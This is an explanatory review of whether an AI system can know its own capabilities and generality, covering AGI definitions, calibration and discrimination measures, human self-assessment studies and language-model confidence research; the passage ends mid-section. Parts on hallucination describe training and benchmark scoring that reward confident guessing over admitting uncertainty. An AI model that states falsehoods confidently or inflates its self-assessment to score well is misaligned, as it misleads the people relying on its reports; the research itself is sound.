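# Can a general intelligence know whether it is general? Self-knowledge and the verification of an AI system's own capabilities

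## What would an AI have to know in order to know that it is general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly refers to an AI system that is competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the system must do them, and how much time, computation and outside help it may use. People who argue over whether a system qualifies usually judge it from outside, by testing it or watching what it does at work. Whether the system itself could know is a separate question about capability self-knowledge, meaning a system's accurate beliefs about what it can and cannot do. The literature on capability self-knowledge comes from machine learning and from the older fields of statistics, logic, the psychology of confidence and the theory of knowledge.

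Most of the systems at issue run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected numerical units, and developers train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this training into stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and picks up broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer, that let it pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does so with little or no human oversight. Engineers call the software that connects the model to its tools scaffolding, or a harness.

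What an AI can do depends on its harness as well as its model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and a chat interface. The answer to "what can I do?" therefore changes when the same model is given a browser and somewhere to run code.

### An answer, a task and a range of tasks

A generality claim states that a system reaches a specified level on a specified share of a specified range of tasks, within specified resources. An agent makes such a claim if it answers "yes" when a user asks whether it could do nine tenths of the work that office staff do on computers, to the standard of a competent employee, in the same hours. A system may also assess itself more narrowly. A model that gives 1648 as the year of the Peace of Westphalia may have some confidence that this answer is right. An agent asked to repair a fault in a software project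 may estimate its chance of succeeding before it opens a file.

Researchers have studied models' confidence in their answers much more than their confidence that they can do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish "after-the-fact" confidence, which a model reports once it has an answer, from "in-advance" confidence, which it reports before making an attempt. A test of in-advance confidence can easily measure the other kind by accident, because a model that reasons before it replies can solve a short coding problem in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in that solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero in their tests on single-step tasks.

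Even very good forecasts of this kind do not amount to a generality claim. The forecast about the repair concerns one job, while the claim about office work concerns a population of jobs, most of which the agent has never met and could not list. The truth of that claim depends on how common each kind of job is, and it can be true even if the agent fails at some of them. An agent that botches the repair may still manage nine tenths of office work, and it could know this without knowing which jobs make up the rest.

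None of this rules out, in principle, an AI knowing that it is general. A family doctor can know that she will cope with most of next year's patients, though she has not met all of them. But her knowledge depends on next year's patients being much like last year's, and anyone who wants to make the same claim about an AI system has to specify which tasks correspond to the patients.

### General relative to what

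Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds that requirement into the definition. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), and the statement has no truth value until someone has filled in all five places:

- A is the agent, which can be any rule, with or without memory and chance, for turning a history of observations into actions.
- T is the task family, the set of tasks under consideration. Each task pairs an environment with a way of scoring what happens in it.
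- μ is the task distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each task.
- Π is the performance measure, normally the agent's expected score on a task, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- B is the resource budget: computation, memory, practice attempts, time and calls to outside tools.

An agent counts as an AGI, relative to those choices, if it satisfies nine axioms. The one that carries the ordinary sense of "general" is the breadth axiom:

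Pr over τ ~ μ [ Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random from μ, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks on which the agent may fall short. With θ at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the axiom requires the agent to perform at 0.7 or better on at least 90% of tasks drawn from μ. The other axioms include learning within a task, transfer between tasks, robustness and tool use. One of them requires the agent's confidence in its own success to be accurate, so this definition, like some others, makes a degree of self-knowledge part of being general.

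A pass mark penalizes uneven performance more than an average does. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) starts from the simpler idea that a model's generality is its expected performance over the task distribution. By that measure, an agent that scores 0.5 on every task is as general as one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. With a pass mark of 0.5, the breadth axiom separates them, because the even agent passes every task and the uneven one fails half.

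Whether an agent satisfies the breadth axiom depends on μ. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 at translating business letters and 0.40 at repairing software, with the pass mark still at 0.7 and the allowed shortfall still at 0.1. In an office where 95% of jobs are translations and the rest are software repairs, the agent has a 95% chance of doing a random job well, so it satisfies the axiom. In an office that splits its work evenly between the two, the chance is 50% and the same agent fails the axiom.

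Majumdar proves the general point with a more extreme case. He puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, then all of it on a task the agent does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The result is mathematically slight, because any share depends on what one is counting. Oddly, he presents the breadth axiom as excluding competence in a single domain, yet in his proof an agent passes under a distribution that contains one task. The axiom excludes narrow agents only if whoever makes the claim has already chosen a wide distribution.

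His conclusion that there is no distribution-independent notion of AGI goes a little too far where breadth is concerned. An agent that reaches the pass mark on every task in the family satisfies the breadth axiom however the tasks are weighted. His own result for finite families supports this, since it shows that an agent's lowest average over all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. So the claim "at least 0.7 on everything in T" can be stated fully without μ, though it still requires T, Π and B. No agent is likely to meet it on a range broad enough to include very hard problems. The claims people actually make allow some failures, and for those the task frequencies given by μ matter.

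*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Its "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Here the task set T is all non-physical tasks, the performance threshold θ is the median skilled adult, and the share of tasks the system may fail, δ, is a little under a half. But "most" depends on how tasks are counted, which the definition leaves unspecified. If one list breaks writing into a hundred tasks and mathematics into three, and another does the reverse, a system that is good at writing but poor at mathematics can pass on the first and fail on the second.

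### The intrinsic view

Someone who thinks generality is a property of the agent itself will object that this argument confuses the property with a way of measuring it. A runner brings the same fitness to each race, even though whether she wins depends on the race. On this view, the agent has some fixed degree of generality, and the two offices only reveal different parts of it.

Dhar and colleagues call a position of this kind "realism" and argue that evaluation can do without it. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all three sports and gets a robot that transfers flexibly between them. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third posits a hidden "athletic intelligence" from which skill at each sport is supposed to follow, and fails because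 no such finite quantity can reconcile the demands of the three sports. Dhar and colleagues assert this last step more than they prove it. By their own description, the successful robot has learned a representation that serves for all three sports, and a realist could reasonably reply that this is what "athletic intelligence" meant.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a view similar to the intrinsic view but more careful. Its measure is meant to apply to a single agent, regardless of how other agents perform or how many test items each subject has. An agent is fully general if it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. This separates capability, which is how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets, from generality, which is how completely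 it covers the tasks below that point. A savant has high capability and low generality, and an assistant that can do many simple things has the opposite.

They illustrate the idea with two agents that have the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. Sorting the 24 underlying test items by difficulty makes the second look more general. It is reliable on easy items and does much worse on harder ones, while the first is erratic at every level of difficulty and gets every item in one subject wrong.

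This frees generality from the frequencies in μ but makes it depend on a scale of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scale plays a prominent role. Other accounts also keep a reference point of this kind. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by the skills themselves, but still ties any measure of it to a chosen scope of tasks. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes furthest from the intrinsic view, treating intelligence as a property only of agents-in-contexts.

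The dispute matters less for self-knowledge than one might expect. If generality were an inner property, a system might be able to detect it by inspecting itself, without trying any tasks. But to conclude that it could do nine tenths of office work, it would also have to know that the property brings success at office work, which is still a claim about a range of tasks it has mostly not encountered.

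### Being general, believing it, knowing it, proving it

A system can be general without believing that it is. Developers could train a very capable system to describe itself as a simple assistant, and it might plan as if it were one. "Belief" here can simply mean a stable tendency to assert a claim, give it a high probability and act on it. There is some evidence that current models have beliefs in this sense. When Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding work with a penalty for failure, the models accepted and declined jobs roughly in line with the probabilities they had stated.

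A system that wrongly believes it is general does not know that it is, because only truths can be known (philosophers call this principle factivity). A true belief can also fall short of knowledge. Suppose a system comes to believe that it is general because its training text contains thousands of statements that modern AI is generally intelligent, and the belief happens to be true. The same text would have produced the same belief even if the system were not general. Most philosophers would deny that the system knows it is general, though they disagree about what else knowledge requires.

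A system might know that it is general without being able to prove it to others, because a proof has to persuade someone who does not already trust the system, with evidence that person can check. A woman may know that she locked her front door but be unable to show this to a colleague at work. Conversely, testers might establish to everyone's satisfaction that a system is general while the system has no view on the subject. Majumdar also separates satisfying his definition from certifying that an agent satisfies it. His undecidability theorem concerns certification and states that no computable procedure can certify correctly for all agents.

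### Where the knowledge could come from

Introspection would be the source of knowledge most distinctive to the system. A model might have an internal signal that it knows the date of the Peace of Westphalia, and it might have better access to that signal than an outsider who sees only its answers. Philosophers call this privileged access. But such a signal arises when the model is given a question, so the model has none to consult for tasks it has never met.

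An AI can avoid that problem by using its track record on past tasks to predict how it will do on future ones, as the doctor does. This works only to the extent that the future tasks resemble the past ones. Many models also begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so they can know their record only if they are given a log that somebody else kept.

At that point the evidence has become testimony, which also includes test results from the developer, statements in a prompt, and everything about AI in the training text. Developers collect the training text before the model exists, so its claims about what AI systems can do describe earlier systems. Post-training and prompts can supply newer facts, but their value as evidence depends on whether their source is reliable.

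Finally, proving the claim would mean deriving it from descriptions of the system and the tasks, much as a programmer can prove that a short sorting routine always sorts. This would require a formal description of the range of tasks instead of a sample of past ones, and it is hard to see what that description would be for office work.

### How to score a system's confidence

Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking, have long asked people how sure they are and compared the replies with the results. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two easily confused properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often someone is right, so 80% of the claims a well-calibrated person makes at 80% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures,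 whatever its general level.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher estimate, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Barkan and colleagues and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) both measure it this way in AI systems.

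An agent can perfectly separate its successes from its failures and still be badly calibrated, as an example adapted from Fleming and Lau shows. An agent attempts ten repair jobs. It gives six of them a 90% chance of success and succeeds at all six, and it gives the other four an 80% chance and fails at all four. Its mean estimate is (6 × 90 + 4 × 80) / 10 = 86%, but its actual success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by 26 percentage points. Yet in all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a success and a failure, the success had the higher estimate, so the AUROC is exactly 1.

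The table compares this agent with two others that had the same six successes and four failures. It includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better.

| Estimates on the six successes | Estimates on the four failures | Mean estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
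| 90% each | 80% each | 86% | 26 points | 1.00 | 0.262 |
| 90% each | 80% on three, 95% on one | 87.5% | 27.5 points | 0.75 | 0.288 |
| 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The agent that answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which jobs to give it. A manager who had learned that the top-row agent's "80%" means failure could use its estimates to pick out all six good jobs. The constant agent still gets the better Brier score, so a single combined score can hide the difference that matters for a given purpose.

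The constant agent is better informed about its own generality than the agent in the top row. If the ten jobs are a fair sample of the range, 60% is the right estimate of the share of that range it can do, even though it cannot tell which jobs those are. The agent in the top row ranks the jobs perfectly but is badly wrong about how many it can do. A high AUROC in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a system could judge its own generality.

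Asking the system outright does not help much either. Fleming and Lau point out that when someone rates their own memory from 1 to 10, a mismatch with their test results could come from a habit of giving high or low ratings or from not knowing how well they remember, and a single rating cannot show which. An answer to "Are you a general intelligence?" is also a single rating. Collecting separate estimates on many tasks and checking each against the outcome can distinguish the two causes, but only for the kinds of task tested.

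## Must a general intelligence know its own limits?

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any work that would otherwise need a human. His definition did not mention self-knowledge. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" in its definition, along with autonomy and the ability to solve new problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes both definitions, and its own account is closer to the 2007 one.

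### Definitions that require self-knowledge

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions and metacognition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Metacognition has three parts. The first is knowledge of one's own abilities, limits and habits, which they admit could simply count as knowledge about the world. The second is monitoring, which includes estimating the chance that an answer or action will succeed and noticing errors. The third is control, such as responding to an error by correcting it or changing strategy.

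Burnell and colleagues propose to test each of ten faculties in the same three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, preferably private ones that it cannot have seen in training, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people on any one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, so a system in the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on metacognition would fall short.

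This is a strong conclusion to draw from what they call a hypothesis. They argue that each faculty matters for real work, but concede that researchers have not yet demonstrated the link. Good tests of metacognition are also scarce. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework under the same title, they launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

In DeepMind's earlier "levels" framework, Morris and colleagues called metacognitive capabilities "key prerequisites" for generality. They use the word "metacognitive" broadly, to cover learning new skills and modelling other minds as well as knowing when to ask for help. They include learning for a reason directly related to generality, which is that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They include knowing when to ask for help because people need it to work with the system safely. That is a good reason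 to want the ability, but a system could lack it and still do a great deal. They also leave open whether a system must pass the metacognitive tasks or can make up for failing them by doing well on other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with calling these capabilities prerequisites.

Majumdar leaves no such room, since calibration is one of his nine axioms. For each task τ, the agent has to report a confidence c(τ) between 0 and 1 that it will succeed, and for every interval I of confidence values:

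| Pr(S | c(τ) ∈ I) − E[c(τ) | c(τ) ∈ I] | ≤ ε

Here S is the event that the agent reaches the pass mark, E is the average, and ε is a small tolerance. If the agent puts its chances of success between 0.7 and 0.8 on some set of tasks, its success rate on that set must be within ε of its average confidence.

The axiom ties the agent's average confidence to its overall success rate when I covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and that success rate is the quantity in the breadth axiom. With ε at 0.05, an agent that passes 90% of tasks must have an average confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. So an agent that is general in Majumdar's sense has an accurate estimate of its own breadth, but the estimate is spread across its confidence in individual tasks. The agent would have to average its confidence over a fair sample of tasks to recover the estimate, and the axiom doesn't require it to answer correctly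 when asked whether it is general.

The axiom also has some odd consequences. Suppose an agent passes 95% of tasks but always puts its chances at 60%. Under the axiom, it is not an AGI, even if it satisfies the other eight. If a programmer adds a line of code that replaces every "60%" with "95%", the agent satisfies the calibration axiom, but it has gained no new abilities and still cannot tell which tasks it will fail. A more meaningful self-knowledge requirement would have to include discrimination as well as calibration.

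### Definitions that leave it out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides general intelligence into ten parts, but metacognition is not among them. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each part counts for up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

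The item closest to self-knowledge is "retrieval precision", which covers how accurately a system recalls facts and whether it avoids making them up. A system that notices when it does not know something will do better on this item, but the item does not score the system's own estimate of whether it will be right. The list also includes attributing mental states to others, but has no matching item for the system's view of itself. An AI could therefore in principle score 100% and still be quite wrong about what it can do.

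In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, meaning strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They judge what counts as sufficient from clear cases, such as humans, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which are not. In the university's account of the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues credit the leading models with the first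 two.

Neither the definition nor the tiers covers a system's view of its own abilities. The comment comes closest to the subject when it replies to objections. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, these include that language models lack a sense of self and that they "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. One Daily Nous reader suggested that this answer misses a difference, because a philosophy professor who answers specific questions can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable.

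In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this approach gathers signs of intelligence without ascribing self-knowledge to the system. He describes intelligence as an inner state that includes an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. But doubt also has outward signs, such as checking an answer or asking for help. Burnell and colleagues test metacognition by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Someone could accept Chen and colleagues' behavioural method and add self-assessment to the abilities it tests for.

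Whether a definition of general intelligence should require self-knowledge depends on how much poor self-knowledge harms performance. If an agent arranging a complicated trip books the wrong date and does not notice, it fails the task, and its score falls without any separate test of metacognition. If an agent's mistaken view of itself never harmed its work, anyone who defines generality by performance would see no reason to count that mistake against it. The best reply is that ordinary tests hide this harm. Testers choose the tasks, decide when the system has finished and mark the result, whereas an agent working alone has to decide which jobs to accept, when to check its work and when to stop. The case for requiring self-knowledge is therefore strongest for unsupervised agents, and weaker where a manager assigns the jobs or automated tests check every software repair.

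If self-knowledge is part of generality, a system that misjudges its abilities is less general, and a fully general system could not be badly wrong about what it can do. Otherwise, a system could do everything in the stated range without knowing that it could. We can test this requirement against humans, since nearly everyone in this debate treats them as generally intelligent.

### How well people know their own abilities

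People know their abilities only moderately well. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2012) combined 154 results from 41 studies that compared people's estimates of their own cognitive ability with their test scores. The overall correlation was 0.33, which means the estimates account for about 11% of the variation in scores. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses covering academic, medical, sporting and other skills, and found an average correlation of 0.29.

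Both analyses found that people judge their abilities more accurately when the question is narrower. Zell and Krizan report a stronger relationship between self-ratings and performance when people rated a specific skill instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar or simple. Freund and Kasten found that people judged their numerical ability more accurately than their general cognitive ability. People are therefore rather bad at answering the question closest to "am I generally capable?"

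These correlations measure only whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, so they would not change if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. They also do not show that people cannot tell which tasks are beyond them. Most people know that they cannot fly a helicopter or read Finnish, but studies of intelligence or medical skill do not measure this kind of self-knowledge.

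The best-known claim about human self-assessment is that the least able are the most mistaken. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave Cornell University students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with their peers. Across the studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In one study, 45 students took a 20-question logic test. The bottom quarter thought they had answered about 14 questions correctly but got fewer than 10 right. The top quarter scored at the 86th percentile but placed their test performance at the 68th.

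Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that some tasks require the same skill to do them and to judge the result. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them. Two further experiments supported this. In one, students saw how others had answered a grammar test, and the best performers corrected their estimates of their own standing while the worst did not. In the other, poor performers became better at recognising how badly they had done after a short training in logic.

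The pattern in the percentiles is much weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. Suppose that everyone in a large group, regardless of ability, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is the 87.5th, will underestimate by 22.5. This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result, although the able people in this group have no more insight than the others. Whenever two measures are imperfectly related, people chosen for extreme results on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

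Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, argued that regression and a general tendency to rate oneself above average together explain the pattern. In their replication, the errors of low and high scorers were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either effect, and they found no sign that metacognitive skill accounted for the pattern. Kruger and Dunning replied the same year that the replication had used unreliable tests and poor measures of metacognition, and that regression could not explain their own experiments, including the one on training.

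Later studies have supported each position. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, compared self-rated and measured intelligence in 929 people. If less able people had less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the trend between the two, or the trend should bend. Neither happened to any notable degree. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers*, repeated the grammar and logic studies on a large scale. In the model that best fitted their results, low performers were worse at telling whether each answer was right.

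The second approach is more informative because it examines people's judgements of individual answers as well as a single overall rating. Low performers probably do have some extra difficulty in seeing their errors, at least where checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it, but much of the gap between their self-ratings and their scores would appear without it. An AI system's weakness in a subject could likewise weaken its judgement of its own performance in that subject. A capable system could still misjudge its ability, as Kruger and Dunning's best students misjudged their own standing.

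### People and models on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with four chatbots of the time, versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (originally called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They asked both groups how confident they were in their answers on American football results, Oscar winners, a drawing-recognition game, trivia and life at a university. The models were slightly better than people at matching their confidence to their accuracy and at being surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Both groups tended to be overconfident. These results are evidence against the view that models' errors are completely unpredictable, at least for questions of these kinds.

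People and models differed most clearly after the task, when people often adjusted their estimates of their performance but ChatGPT and Gemini often did not. In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches. It recognised fewer than one on average, yet afterwards estimated its score at more than 14. These systems are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models perform. But it does show that a system can look as well calibrated as a person on average and still fail to learn from an obvious failure. Learning from such failures is the part of metacognition that an agent working alone would need most.

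*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models share the human tendency to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does. But when a prompt told a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson, its confidence shifted to match the stereotype while its accuracy stayed the same. A person playing an expert might also sound surer than she is, but she could usually drop the role if someone asked for her real opinion. It is harder to say whether a model has a more accurate estimate to fall back on.

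### Are people general intelligences at all?

If general intelligence strictly required accurate self-knowledge, many of the people in these studies would not qualify. One could accept that result. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues for a different reason that humans are not general intelligences: they can do only some of the tasks that are possible for an intelligent system. An AI that matched a human would therefore be human-level without being general. Majumdar agrees that humans meet no formal notion of generality, because their competence reflects the environment and culture they have adapted to. He gives the example of large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines but beyond people.

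The argument is sound if "general" means competent at everything, but then it excludes machines as well. Majumdar himself points out that a sufficiently broad class of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can solve. In the more usual sense, which covers a limited range of tasks and allows some failures, weakness at arithmetic does not disqualify anyone. Morris and colleagues take this view, noting that individual humans perform unevenly across tasks but are still generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues start from the assumption that individual humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that even humans lack it, which they call coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI.

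If people do count, a general intelligence cannot be required to have more self-knowledge than people have. The human baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose would set the requirement at about that level. The correlations of about 0.3 cannot serve as the pass mark, because they are calculated across many people and a single AI system has no such correlation. Testers would instead have to ask the system and each person to predict their own results on many different tasks. A system could do as well as most people at this, notice many of its errors and turn down jobs that are plainly beyond it, yet still have only a vague idea of how capable it is overall.

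## Can a model tell which questions it can answer?

People may be good at telling which questions they can answer even if they have only a vague idea of how capable they are overall. Researchers can easily test language models for this ability, because a computer can ask a model thousands of short questions and mark the answers. The results are also relevant to generality, because a system can estimate its own breadth by averaging its confidence on individual tasks only if that confidence is well calibrated.

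### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models at the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Nearly all of their tests used models that had only been pre-trained.

P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The model first answers a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" It then sees the question again with its own reply as a "proposed answer", and is asked whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)".

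When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Its judgements of short answers improved further when the prompt also included five of its own attempts at the question. But a model has no explicit way to tell that the proposed answer is its own, so P(True) is closer to skill at marking answers than to self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues themselves describe it as addressing a question about the world.

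P(IK), for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers had to train models to produce this estimate. They collected 30 answers from the model to each trivia question, with some randomness so that the answers varied. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an output to the network and trained the whole model so that this output predicted the labels from the question.

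The table gives the results for the largest model. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
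| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by whether it could solve them, but the probabilities it gave were far from accurate. On the missing-word questions, its estimates were worse than a constant 50%, because it gave nearly all of them a low probability. School maths word problems are the best test of unfamiliar work, since neither version of the model had trained on them. Broader training raised the AUROC on these problems from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one. Averaging such estimates over a new range of tasks would be a poor measure of what share of them the model can do.

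P(IK) rose when the prompt included helpful information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. Its estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, even though its training had included only questions without accompanying text. Hints on maths problems also raised P(IK), though wrong hints raised it somewhat too. P(IK) might still mainly reflect how hard a question is for anyone, and only a comparison with outside predictors can settle this.

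### How training can spoil the report

Kadavath and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to the models people use, which have been through post-training. In a quick experiment, models trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, looked badly calibrated. Raising the "temperature", a setting that evens out a model's probabilities without changing which option comes top, removed much of the problem on three tests. So the training had distorted the probabilities but largely preserved the information about uncertainty.

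*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints similar charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Its explanation of why models state falsehoods starts with pre-training. If somebody's birthday appears in the training text once or never, no pattern in the text distinguishes the right date from the other 364. A model that has learned what such sentences usually look like will still produce a date, usually a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. They deny that falsehoods are inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know".

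Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scheme, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better policy. The team also asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

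Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

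which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets on average 57 + 8 = 65 right and 35 wrong. If it answers only the 60, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. With one point per right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, guessing scores higher, 65 to 57. If each wrong answer loses three points, the model scores 65 − 105 = −40 by guessing and 57 − 9 = 48 by abstaining. The guessing and abstaining versions have the same knowledge, including of which questions are doubtful, so a model's habit of guessing is weak evidence that it cannot tell when it is guessing.

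Kalai and colleagues show what the marking rewards, but they do not test whether changing the marking changes a model. Developers do not usually train directly on the benchmarks that rank their models, so the marking can affect a model only through what developers choose to optimise. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages, because a model that guesses every time could still add "20% sure" without losing a point. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a mechanism that better explains inflated confidence. Developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and people often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. A language model trained to score well on those predictions therefore learns to sound sure.

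### Games that do not ask for a confidence rating

If training can distort what a model reports about its confidence, it makes sense to look at how the model acts instead. Psychologists do this with animals, which cannot report their confidence, by letting them skip a trial when unsure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method into two games for language models. He tested models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in its non-thinking mode. The questions came from 447 hard science problems and 500 obscure facts, with each set in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

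In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a fictional teammate did on similar questions. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions the model would probably get wrong. A model that can detect its own uncertainty and acts on it should pass those questions to the teammate.

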